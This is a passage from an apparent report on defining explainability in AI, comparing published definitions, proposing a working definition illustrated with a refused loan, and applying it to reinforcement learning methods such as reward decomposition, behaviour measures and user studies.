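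The criteria have no common scale, so two careful people could weigh them differently and choose different definitions, though they could at least say what they disagreed about. The philosopher P. F. Strawson raised a more basic objection. He argued that replacing an everyday concept with a technical one changes the subject instead of answering the original question. The objection has some force in law. A bank may adopt an exact definition for its own tests, but an applicant who invokes the GDPR is entitled to an explanation in the court's sense of the word, even if the bank's definition differs.

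## The elements most definitions share, and what they leave out

To check whether its refusal letters explain anything, a bank needs a definition, and it could reasonably start with what existing definitions agree on. The table compares eight definitions on seven elements: the target, the recipient, the information that passes between them, the resulting understanding, the purpose, the context, and whether the account must be true to the model.

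"Yes" means the definition mentions the element. "Partly" means the wording is weak or incomplete, or appears only in a companion definition. Aims that a source states elsewhere don't count.

| Definition | Target | Recipient | Information | Understanding | Purpose | Context | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
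| Rudin | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Montavon and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Biran and Cotton | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chazette and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

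These definitions cover different terms. Rudin, Doshi-Velez and Kim, and Biran and Cotton define interpretability, while Montavon and colleagues define a single explanation. Rudin's row uses her definition of an interpretable model because she reserves "explainable" for the opaque models she argues against. Biran and Cotton's row uses the wording about a system's "operations", but Miller's adaptation, about the cause of a decision, would get the same marks.

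### Marks that somebody could dispute

Fourteen of the 56 marks are "Partly", and another reader might move several of them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition refers to an ability to explain or present but only implies that there is something to be explained or presented. Montavon and colleagues mention a human only in their companion definition of an interpretation. Rudin's interpretable model is useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. A model in which risk always rises with debt could meet the second condition without being designed for any particular reader.

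The understanding column required the most judgement. It has a "Yes" only where the recipient is supposed to understand the target itself. ISO/IEC 22989 asks a system to express the important factors in a way humans can understand, which is less. An applicant can understand the sentence "debt influenced the result" and still not understand the refusal. (The standard also covers only a system's results. Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, from the telecoms company, suggests extending it to behaviour more generally.)

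None of the eight definitions explicitly requires the recipient to understand more than before. Moshkovitz and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a heatmap that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. A radiologist who had already found the lesion may understand the heatmap perfectly but learn nothing from it, because it doesn't identify any risk factors or help anyone decide what to do next.

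The purpose column is nearly empty because of the rule about aims. DARPA's programme web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists helping people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI as a goal, separate from the three abilities that make up the definition. ITI (2022), a technology trade association, says the definition in ISO/IEC 22989 is meant to answer why a system made its decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one. That narrows the question but doesn't specify how anyone will use the answer.

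Two definitions come close to requiring that an explanation be true. ISO/IEC 22989 refers to factors "influencing" the results, and Montavon and colleagues to features that "have contributed" to a decision. A letter that attributed a decision to a postcode the formula never used would fail both. But a letter wrongly stating that debt had counted in the applicant's favour might pass, since debt did contribute. DARPA's phrase "their rationale" suggests the system's actual rationale, and Rudin's readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe the model. The other four definitions don't address truth unless "understand" has the strict sense that rules out false accounts. On that reading, the definitions from Biran and Cotton, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, and Chazette and colleagues would all come closer to requiring truth.

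ISO/IEC also define explainability in a separate specification, TS 6254. Using that definition instead of the one in ISO/IEC 22989 would change three marks in the row. Understanding would become "Yes". Information would become "No", because TS 6254 does not require the system to express anything. Truth would also become "No", because the ISO/IEC draft counts justifications as reasons even if they played no part in the decision.

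### Nearly universal, common and contested

Every definition includes, at least in part, a target, a recipient and some connection with understanding. Six of the eight also mention information at least in part. Context and purpose are rare. Half the definitions hint at truth, but none states it outright.

Dhaini and colleagues interviewed specialists in language models, and three themes recurred in how the specialists described explainability: a particular prediction, understanding why the model made it, and explaining the model to an end user. These match the three elements that most definitions share, but the interviews are only a partial check because the specialists have presumably read some of the same definitions.

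Purpose and context look less rare in a larger sample. The full list of recurring elements in *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability* includes five kinds of objective, from epistemic to ethical, as well as time pressure and the stakes. But it has no entry named correctness, truth or faithfulness, so the gap in the truth column probably doesn't result from the choice of these eight definitions.

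Authors who care about truth often make it a standard for judging explanations rather than part of the definition. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) discusses explanations of a refused loan and holds that people must evaluate them both for how easily users understand them and for how faithfully they describe the system's actual mechanisms. Veneri et al. (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, likewise treat faithfulness and plausibility as two properties that an explanation can have. On this approach, a false account still counts as an explanation, though a bad one. That is harmless when researchers are ranking methods, but it is a serious problem when a law or contract requires only "an explanation", because a false one would satisfy it.

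### A working basis

The following sentence is this report's own synthesis, and none of the eight sources states it:

> A **target** is explainable to a **recipient** in a **context** if the recipient can get true **information** about the target that lets them understand it well enough for a **purpose**.

Only part of this definition comes from the table. It includes target, recipient and understanding because nearly every definition there does, and information because most do. It also includes context, purpose and truth because it works badly without them.

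A definition needs to include the explanation's purpose because purpose changes what the recipient needs. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed answers from 34 people, who could each choose several goals. Twenty wanted explanations to reveal patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug a model, while only three mentioned complying with regulations. ITI makes the same point about law, where a user who wants to challenge a decision needs very different information from a regulator evaluating a system's safety.

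Context is necessary because "can get" and "enables" mean little without limits on time and help. Researchers might decipher the bank's neural network in ten years, but that would not make it explainable to an applicant who has a month to object. Truth is necessary because, as CK's case suggested, someone who is given a false account may dispute the wrong thing.

For the refused loan, the slots might look like this:

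| Slot | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Target | The lender's refusal of this application |
| Recipient | The applicant, who has no training in lending |
| Context | A one-page letter, with a month to object |
| Information | The recorded income, debt and years in the job; the points each added or removed; the score of 0.5 and the 1.0 needed |
| Purpose | Finding a mistake in the lender's records |

Suppose the applicant earns $40,000 but the lender recorded $30,000. Her correct score is 1.5, so she should have got the loan. She can spot the error from this letter. The statement about $3,333 less debt would not reveal it, though it would help an applicant with correct records who wanted a loan next year.

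### A memory dump, a comforting story and an unread formula

A complete record of a computation is accurate but usually impossible to follow. Sheh and Monteath point out that almost any program could "explain" itself by dumping the contents of its memory at every instruction, but they consider this useful only for trivial problems. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) quotes a 2017 paper in which Doshi-Velez and others argue that the law requires an account of how certain factors led to an outcome, not of the flow of bits through the system.

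On the working basis, the dump of the bank's network fails as an explanation for the applicant because she couldn't work out from it, even in a month, why she was refused. A dump might still pass if the slots were filled differently. For example, a programmer who suspects a coding error in the three-term formula needs just such a record, showing the running total going from 3.0 to 0.0 to 0.5.

An explanation can also have the opposite fault and be easy to follow but false. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant because of her debt, but tells her that her application was strong and the month's lending money had run out. She understands this easily and feels better. She reapplies the next month with the same debt, and the lender refuses her again. The explanation fails on the working basis because it is not true of the refusal. ISO/IEC 22989 and Montavon and colleagues' definition would also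 exclude it, since the lending budget had no influence on the score. Chazette and colleagues' definition excludes it only if "understand" is meant in the strict sense.

Moshkovitz and colleagues raise an apparent exception. They consider faithfulness typically necessary, but allow that it may not be when a user wants to know only whether to rely on a particular output. The working basis can still require truth in this case, but about the model's reliability rather than how it works. "The model is right about 95% of applicants like this one" reveals nothing about how the model works, but it is useless if the figure is wrong. Sheh and Monteath would allow a service robot to give an acceptable reason for a detour in place of the true one, but under the working basis that reason would not explain the detour.

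The last case is a simple model that nobody has asked about, such as the lender's formula on a public web page that has never had a visitor. Biran and Cotton's definition suggests that the formula is explainable, because a human can understand its operations. But Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require an AI to produce details or reasons, and the formula produces only scores. The ISO/IEC specification supports calling the formula explainable, with its note that explainability includes enabling people to interpret a system for themselves. The ISO/IEC draft adds that they can do so from observation, "without an explicit act of expression".

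The working basis gives the same answer because it depends on what the recipient *can* get. The formula is explainable to anyone who could find the page and do the arithmetic, even though nobody has explained it to anyone. If the lender locked the formula in a safe, it would still be explainable to staff with a key, but not to applicants.

### Objections

The three elements that nearly all the definitions share are too weak to decide anything. The comforting story meets all three, since it has a target and a recipient and leaves the recipient with a sense of understanding. Truth, context and purpose settled the hard cases, but most of the definitions lack them. Anyone who rejects the story on those grounds is therefore choosing to require them, and can't claim that the whole field already agrees.

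The full sentence narrows the argument over whether the bank should replace its network with a readable rule, but doesn't settle it. The auditor wants to find unfair patterns across all applicants, so she and the head of lending can ask whether any true information about the network would let her do that in the time she has. If not, the network is not explainable to her for that purpose, however good the refusal letters are.

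Definitions that leave the purpose of an explanation open also allow evasion. A bank could declare that its letters serve only to "inform" applicants, and almost any true statement would then count as an explanation. Where the recipient has a right to the explanation, someone other than the bank needs to set its purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union did this in CK's case by tying her explanation to her ability to contest the decision.

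Another objection is that the main difficulty in the sentence is the word "understand", which it leaves unexplained. Leue and colleagues try to resolve this by saying that people understand a target if and only if they have "one or several understanding-related abilities", a condition they base on Speith and colleagues' work. But requiring only one ability is too weak, because an applicant who can recognise 0.5 as a score would already count as understanding her refusal. In the working basis, the ability required depends on the purpose, so an applicant who wants to find a mistake must be able to tell a wrong figure from a right one.

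This reply works less well for people who simply want to know. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that understanding what a model is doing may itself be the goal, in which case the purpose slot adds nothing. A researcher could ask such people to predict new cases, but would have to justify choosing that test.

The most radical objection is that the definitions have no common core. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that board games, card games and ball games resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family, but that no single feature is common to all games. *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability* comes close to this view by describing explainability and interpretability as overlapping regions of a larger space.

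The table supports the objection. If only "Yes" marks count, no element appears in every definition. Rudin's only "Yes" is for the target, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's only "Yes" is for the recipient, so by that count these two definitions share nothing. The case for a shared core therefore depends on the "Partly" marks. Some of these are well justified, since explaining requires an object whether or not a definition names one. Rudin's "Partly" for understanding is less well justified, because it is based on how she uses the word "explanation" rather than on her definition of an interpretable model.

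The working basis can still be useful if the definitions have no common core. It is a replacement of the kind Carnap described, and people can judge it by what it helps them do. A family resemblance would mean only that some definitions leave out certain elements, and it is useful to know which elements each one omits. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of "interpretable", for example, doesn't specify what must be explained, so someone who reads that a product is interpretable in their sense would know to ask what the seller can explain.

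### What would show that the basis is useful

Filling in the slots should turn a vague claim into one that an experiment could refute. Moshkovitz and colleagues list five requirements for papers on explainability: a clear definition, falsifiable claims, a test of faithfulness, a real application, and an evaluation in the intended setting. The claim "Our loan system is explainable" meets none of them. "Applicants who read this letter can find a wrong figure in their records within ten minutes" names an application and could be false. Even with the slots filled in, someone still has to test faithfulness and carry out the evaluation.

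The basis might also help people choose a method. In the same survey, eight of the 34 respondents did not know which method to use, 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their work, and 15 had trouble explaining the results to end users. A company could test this by having only some of its teams fill in the slots before choosing a method, then comparing how often each group's explanations get used.

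A stricter test would compare the working basis with other definitions. Researchers could collect 40 refusal letters, some accurate and some not, and ask reviewers with access to the scoring formula which letters explain the refusal. Each reviewer would use either the working basis, Chazette and colleagues' definition, Sokol and Flach's equation, or no definition. The researchers would then give the letters to other people and measure who could find errors planted in the records. The bank would have no reason to prefer the working basis if reviewers using it agreed with one another no more than the other reviewers did, or if the letters they approved helped readers no more than the letters they rejected.

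## Applying the shared elements to reinforcement learning

Unlike a lender deciding on a single loan, a robot that carries boxes across a warehouse makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Someone who asks why the robot did something may mean a single turn, a whole trip or a recurring behavior. The working basis can be applied only once they say which, because its first slot is the target.

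### How an agent learns to act

In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the agent which action is right. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which for the robot might consist of its position, speed, battery level and distance to the nearest person. It takes an *action*, such as turning left. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then puts it in a new state and returns a number called the *reward*. The robot's designers might give it 10 points for delivering a box and take away a little for the energy it uses and 20 points for bumping into somebody.

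The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its action in each state, or the probability of each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a 10-point delivery on the third step adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the return.

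The *value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. Many agents learn estimates of Q and pick the action with the highest one. A well-known method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, the maximum is over the actions available in that state, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the robot's estimate for turning left is 3. It turns left, loses 1 point for energy, and arrives in a state where its best action has an estimated value of 6. Judging by this step, turning left is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. With α at 0.5, the estimate moves halfway from 3 to 4.4, to 3.7. Because each update uses the next state's estimate, the reward for a delivery at the end of the trip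 gradually affects the estimates for earlier decisions over many trips.

### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a single decision

Krajna and colleagues give three reasons why researchers have written much less about explaining such agents than about explaining classifiers. Two concern rewards, which may arrive late and are hard to trace to the actions that earned them. If the robot delivers a box after 200 steps, the 10 points don't show which of the 200 mattered. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) mentions the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, reportedly had no insight into the move until he examined the program's calculations.

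The third reason is that the agent shapes its own data. Methods for training classifiers usually assume that the examples are independent, but the robot sees only the states its own actions lead to. If a few early bumps lower its estimate for the right-hand corridor, it may stop going there, and then it can't find out that the corridor is now empty. Its current estimates alone would not reveal this, so an explanation would have to refer to its training.

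These links between decisions limit what the methods from earlier sections can do. Feature attribution might show that the robot's policy made it turn left because of the distance to the nearest person. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that such an answer doesn't show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective, or how the agent would deal with what happens next. Krajna and colleagues call such explanations *reactive* and contrast them with *proactive* ones, which cover later consequences. For example, "A pedestrian appeared in front of the car" is a reactive explanation of why a car stopped. The proactive explanation adds that the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian. Krajna and colleagues admit that most people would infer this from the reactive explanation, but that depends on experience, and few people have much experience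 of how a warehouse robot plans its route.

The same links also make some explanations easier to find. As Dazeley and colleagues argue, the agent is in its present state because of what it did in the previous one, so a sequence of steps suggests a chain of causes. A classifier's decisions about two loan applicants are not linked in this way.

### Six definitions of the field

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) define their subject in quite different ways:

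- Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the word "interpretability". They want a method to extract explanations of a model's decisions, present them in a way non-experts can understand, and ultimately "enable them to predict a model's behaviour".
- Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, want people to understand an agent's decision-making process and outcomes in sequential tasks, which should help them predict what it will do. They also ask for explanations suited to the user.
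- Krajna and colleagues set XRL the goal of explaining "how these policies and their decisions are generated" in a way people can understand.
- Dazeley and colleagues describe XRL as research into explaining an agent's decisions during "temporally separated decision-making tasks".
- Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, takes explainability to be "our understanding of the system's decision-making process".
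- Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers published in October, gives XRL the aim of explaining the actions of an agent that has learned by reinforcement learning.

The table marks the six definitions by the same rules as the eight general ones. None of the six mentions the recipient's context, so the table has a column for time instead.

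| Definition | Target | Recipient | Information | Understanding | Purpose | Truth | Acting over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Qing and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Krajna and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Dazeley and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
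| Bekkemoen | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Saulières | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |

"Partly" under purpose means the definition mentions predicting the agent but not what anyone would do with the prediction. The two definitions with no recipient are short descriptions of a field, and their authors discuss users at length elsewhere. Even so, the target is the only element all six clearly share. In the general definitions, a recipient and some connection with understanding were nearly as common as the target.

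Replacing "agent" with "loan formula" shows which definitions come from supervised learning. Puiutta and Veith's definition still makes sense, because they drew on Doshi-Velez and Kim's general definition and on another that requires users to predict a method's results. Bekkemoen's also still makes sense. Krajna and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for relying on definitions from general XAI, but their own definition of explainability, in terms of inputs and outputs, would apply to any classifier. Qing and colleagues credit Miller with a definition of "RL explainability", although his definition was about the cause of a decision in general.

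A good general definition should also cover agents, so borrowing one is not a fault in itself. But a heatmap for a single step can satisfy a borrowed definition and still leave out everything that makes the agent different from a classifier. Bekkemoen addresses this outside the definition by sorting methods by the questions they answer, such as "why did the agent not do that?", and separately recording whether the answers cover short-term and long-term consequences.

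The field also borrowed its usual way of sorting methods. Puiutta and Veith divided them into intrinsic (the agent is readable by design) and post-hoc, and into local and global. *TREX* (2026) describes this scheme as still in common use. Qing and colleagues object that it ignores rewards and policies, and they instead sort methods by whether they explain the agent's model, reward, states or task. Saulières finds no consensus on any scheme and classifies each method by what it explains and how it does so. The intrinsic and post-hoc labels then fall under "how". This seems better, because a user who knows only that an explanation is post-hoc doesn't know what it explains.

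### What there is to explain

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pooled three surveys, including an earlier version of Saulières's, and found five targets.

| Target | A question about the warehouse robot | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did it turn left just now? | 105 |
| Trajectory | Which moments of this trip led to the crash? | 11 |
| Policy | How does it decide in general? | 192 |
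| Objective | What is it trying to achieve? | 3 |
| Learning | How did its policy come to be like this? | 17 |

Policies and single actions account for 297 of the 328 entries, or 91%. The counts for trajectories, objectives, and learning may be too low, because each had its own category in only one of the three surveys. A paper about an agent's objectives could have ended up under another heading in the other two. But the imbalance is too large for differences in headings to explain all of it.

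*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) divides the subject differently, into three targets of explanation: behaviour, outcomes and predictions. For the robot, these are the left turn, the points it later collects, and its estimate of those points. The last two differ whenever the estimate is wrong. Beechey and colleagues complain that earlier work with Shapley values often left unclear which of the three it was explaining, and that none of it explained outcomes. Baier and colleagues add the agent's representation of its environment. If the robot waits at an open door because its map shows the door as shut, the map needs explaining.

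### Policies that people can read

The auditor who wanted a readable rule in place of the bank's network would ask for a readable policy in reinforcement learning. If there are few states and actions, the policy can be a table of Q-values, where a reader can see that the agent turns left because left has the higher value. Saulières counts 54 papers that train a policy in a readable form. Twenty use hierarchies, in which a high-level policy chooses among simpler ones, 12 use rules, 10 use decision trees, and the rest use graphs, equations or programs.

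Bekkemoen gives two examples for a standard exercise in which an agent drives a cart in a valley. One is a rule: if the cart is on the right slope and moving quickly to the right, accelerate in the positive direction. The other is an equation:

a = 0.62 / log(s₂)

where *a* is the acceleration and s₂ is one of the numbers that describe the cart's state. Anybody with a calculator can follow the equation, but most people would be hard pressed to say what the cart is up to.

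A readable policy is its own explanation, but as Bekkemoen points out, it maps the present state to an action without specifying the consequences. The rule "If a person is within two metres, slow down" could be meant to prevent collisions, or it could exist because slowing down near the packing tables happens to save energy. The loan formula had a similar gap, but that matters little to an applicant. It matters more with an agent, because people often want to know what its actions will lead to.

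Another 34 papers in Saulières's count use *distillation*, which means training an opaque agent first and then fitting a readable surrogate to it. Puiutta and Veith describe a system by Verma and colleagues that used a neural network to guide the search for a short driving program in a racing simulator. The program drove slower laps than the network, but it steered more smoothly and performed better on unseen tracks. If the program itself drives the car, Rudin's objection to surrogates no longer applies, because the program is then the policy.

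If the network keeps driving, though, the objection is stronger than it was for loans. A surrogate that picks the same action 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of matching the network for 100 steps in a row, if mismatches are independent. After the first mismatch, the surrogate may be in a state that the network would never have reached.

Some mismatches between a surrogate and the original agent matter more than others. Taking a different empty corridor does no harm, but failing to brake might. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, criticise most distillation methods for comparing only the actions. Their own method divides the states into regions and gives each region a simple linear formula. It then adds regions where the original agent's value estimates give the formula's action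 a low score. A classifier doesn't have these value estimates. A low score is only a rough guide, however, because a state can score badly whatever the agent does, and a new formula won't help with that. Deproost and colleagues also note that surrogates tend to grow too large for people to read, as the 4,095-node decision tree did.

### Behaviour as a number

Rachum and colleagues argue that the five targets leave out the one people most often complain about. Their example is a music service that answers 10% of all requests with "The Final Countdown". No single choice needs explaining, because there is nothing wrong with the song. Explaining the whole policy would cover millions of other songs that nobody is asking about. What needs explaining is the pattern, which they call a *behaviour*. Existing papers used that word without a formal definition, sometimes as a synonym for "policy". (Beechey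 and colleagues use it for a single decision, so the two papers mean nearly opposite things by it.)

This account of behaviour draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom being a smoker meant being likely to fill and light a pipe in certain conditions. It follows, on this account, that a behaviour consists of actions, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees, and concerns only some situations or some kinds of action. Explanations of one action or one trajectory therefore don't count as explanations of behaviour, because they don't cover anything that recurs across episodes. Explanations of a whole policy are excluded because they aren't limited to some situations or kinds of action, and explanations of objectives or learning because they are not mainly about actions.

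Their definition is short. A *behaviour measure* is any function from policies to numbers,

m: Π → ℝ

where Π is the set of possible policies, and a larger number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. In practice, they suggest choosing a fixed set of situations and averaging the probability of the relevant action over them. Suppose the warehouse robot has a habit of speeding up near people, and its engineers pick three states in which somebody is close:

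| State | Probability of speeding up |
|---|---|
| Person ahead in a corridor | 0.9 |
| Person crossing at a junction | 0.8 |
| Person bending over a box | 0.7 |

The measure is the average of the three probabilities, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8. The question "Why does the robot rush at people?" becomes "Why is this number 0.8?", so different teams can investigate it knowing that they mean the same thing. If retraining lowers the probabilities to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the measure falls to 0.2. A measure can also be defined for a contrastive question, such as "Why does the robot speed up near people more than near shelves?" If the robot speeds up with probability 0.9 when a person is ahead and 0.4 when a shelf is ahead, the measure is the difference, 0.5.

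The calculation uses only the policy's probabilities, so it can be done without running the robot. This also means it leaves out what happens next, so a robot that speeds up and always swerves in time would get the same score as one that speeds up and hits people.

An average can also hide the worst case, since probabilities of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 give 0.8 too. It ignores how often each situation occurs, so the original three probabilities would still give 0.8 if the robot met the first situation a thousand times a day and the others once a year. The definition also allows useless measures, such as a function that gives every policy the number 5, so the four properties depend on the engineers choosing a sensible function.

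Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that that choice can be hard. A driving agent might change lanes to overtake when it is 20 metres behind the next car, or wait until it is 10 metres behind. A measure that checks only the 20-metre situation would give a misleadingly low score to an agent that waits. An agent's probabilities may also be meaningless for situations it never gets into. Overtaking also takes several actions at different times.

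The researchers tested the idea on a simulated motorway, where the agent gains up to 0.4 points a step for speed and loses 1 point for a collision. The agent first learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane, and later sped up again. It then crashed more often, but the extra reward for speed outweighed the added collision penalties. To track the dangerous habit, they picked six situations in which the agent's action led to a crash within two steps, and averaged the probabilities of those actions.

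In this case the explanation was already plain from the rewards. For harder cases, the paper describes how three existing methods could be adapted. One would find the training experiences that raised the number, another would use Shapley values to divide the number among the agent's inputs, and a third would look for the smallest change in policy that lowers it to a chosen level. The paper does not implement any of these. It deliberately leaves open what form an explanation should take, so it contributes to the working basis a precise way to specify the target.

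### One turn, divided into its rewards

At a junction, the warehouse robot can go left through a longer, quiet corridor or right through a shorter, busy one. It goes left. Its estimated values are 4 for left and 2 for right, which shows which action it prefers but gives no reason. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, suggest keeping a separate estimate for each type of reward. The value of an action is then the sum of its parts:

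Q(s, a) = Q_goal(s, a) + Q_energy(s, a) + Q_collision(s, a)

| Type of reward | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Energy | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Collision | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | +2 |

The last column is called a *reward difference explanation*. Left scores 1 point lower on reaching the goal and 2 points lower on energy, but its 5-point advantage on collisions outweighs those losses. The explanation answers "Why left and not right?", the kind of contrastive question Miller found people ask.

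People can take in the whole column when there are only three types of reward. The video game Dota 2 has more than ten, and *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reports that showing people an agent's numerical rewards has overwhelmed them when policies and environments are complex. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It starts with the smallest set of advantages that together exceed the sum of all the disadvantages. In this example the disadvantages add up to 3, so the collision advantage is enough by itself. The explanation then adds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all of those advantages necessary. Without the collision advantage, left would have nothing in its favour, so one disadvantage is enough, and the method uses the largest, which is energy. The shortened explanation is "left, because of collisions,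 in spite of the energy".

In their surveys, Puiutta and Veith classify this method as global and post-hoc, while Krajna and colleagues classify it as local and post-hoc. The table above is clearly local, since it covers one choice in one state. The "post-hoc" label is doubtful because the agent has to learn the separate estimates during training.

How the agent learns its separate reward estimates also affects whether the explanation is true. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an existing method called HRA, which trains the estimate for each type of reward as though the agent would pursue only that type from then on. In a small grid world, the HRA agent stopped in the square directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. The separate estimates showed why. Taking the treasure would end the episode, whereas the agent estimated that after bumping into the wall it could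 still collect both the treasure and some gold, though it never went for either.

That explanation correctly describes the agent's choice, because the agent did add up those estimates and pick the highest total, but it is wrong about what will happen. Beechey and colleagues draw this distinction between predictions and outcomes, and we have to decide which of the two an explanation is about before we can check whether it is true. A programmer looking for the fault needs the agent's actual estimates, including the mistakes, while somebody planning the day's deliveries needs to know what will happen. Juozapaitis and colleagues propose a different training rule, which updates every part according to the action that is best overall. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table, but the proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

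For the robot's left turn, the slots of the working basis look like this:

| Slot | What the reward table supplies |
|---|---|
| Target | The choice of left over right at this junction |
| Information | The differences of −1, −2 and +5 |
| Truth | Holds for the choice if the robot picks the highest total; holds for the future only if the estimates are accurate |
| Recipient | Empty |
| Context | Empty |
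| Purpose | Empty |

The table also doesn't show what the robot detected in the right-hand corridor, why its designers set such a large penalty for collisions, or when the robot expects each reward. To show the timing, *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the value by time step instead, and *TalkToAgent* (2025) offers both kinds of split. Krajna and colleagues note that splitting by type of reward works only where the reward divides naturally into meaningful parts. A game whose only reward is one point for winning has no such parts.

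How much the empty slots matter depends on who is asking. Suppose an engineer thinks the robot is too cautious and wants to know what would happen if she halved the collision penalty. The table is nearly all she needs. The collision estimates would become −0.5 and −3, so left would be worth 4.5 and right 5, and the robot would turn right. This assumes that its behavior after the junction stays the same, which retraining might change. She can also work out that the robot will keep turning left as long as the penalty stays above 60% of its current level.

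A worker who has to walk down the left-hand corridor would learn much less from the same table. She wants to know how likely the robot is to hit her, but the −1 in the table is measured in points. If the penalty for a collision is 20 points and the robot's estimate is accurate, −1 means roughly a 5% chance of a collision, ignoring discounting. If the penalty is 100 points, it means about 1%. The table doesn't include the size of the penalty, so she can't tell which.

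## What studies of reinforcement learning explanations show

Researchers seldom ask users whether an explanation helps them, though the worker in the left-hand corridor could tell the robot's designers that their reward table doesn't help her. Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of the 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning they surveyed, as Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. Testing a method against the working basis requires experiments with people, to see whether they understand the agent well enough for some purpose, and experiments on the agent, to see whether the explanation is true of it.

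### Two experiments from 2019

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a simple war game and recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had taken a course in AI. In the game, an agent had to attack one of four quarters of the map each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damage to itself or its friends.

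One group saw saliency maps (heatmaps of the agent's input). Another saw reward bars, a graphic version of the warehouse robot's reward table. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score. Participants predicted 14 of the agent's decisions and saw the explanation for each only after answering. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

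Participants who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group, but those who saw only one did not. The reward bars also exposed a bug. Eight participants noticed that the agent overestimated the risk of harming its friends, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent had learned its estimates while it was still making some random moves, a few of which hit friendly forts. Its estimates still included these accidents after the random moves had stopped.

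Being able to describe the agent did not make people good at predicting it. Accuracy depended heavily on the situation and did not improve over the 14 decisions. In one case the agent's choice depended on the weight it gave its own health, and everybody who had only reward bars predicted wrongly. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. These results fit Speith and colleagues' view that explaining and predicting are separate abilities. They also fit an earlier result from *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), where maps of the important objects in a Pacman game helped people predict the agent no more than plain screenshots did.

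Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, had more success with prediction. Their agent played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. A participant could ask why the agent had built supply depots instead of barracks, and the system would explain that more depots served the agent's goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. It produced such answers by following a chain of causes from the action to the reward.

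The researchers divided 120 people recruited online into four equal groups. After watching five clips of the game, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new ones. They scored two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer.

| What the group saw | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.9 |
| Causal explanations with extra detail | 10.2 |
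| The variables relevant to the action | 9.0 |
| No explanation | 8.5 |

The basic causal explanations did significantly better than both no explanation and the list of relevant variables, but the detailed version did not. The gain was modest, at about one more correct prediction in eight, and somebody who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

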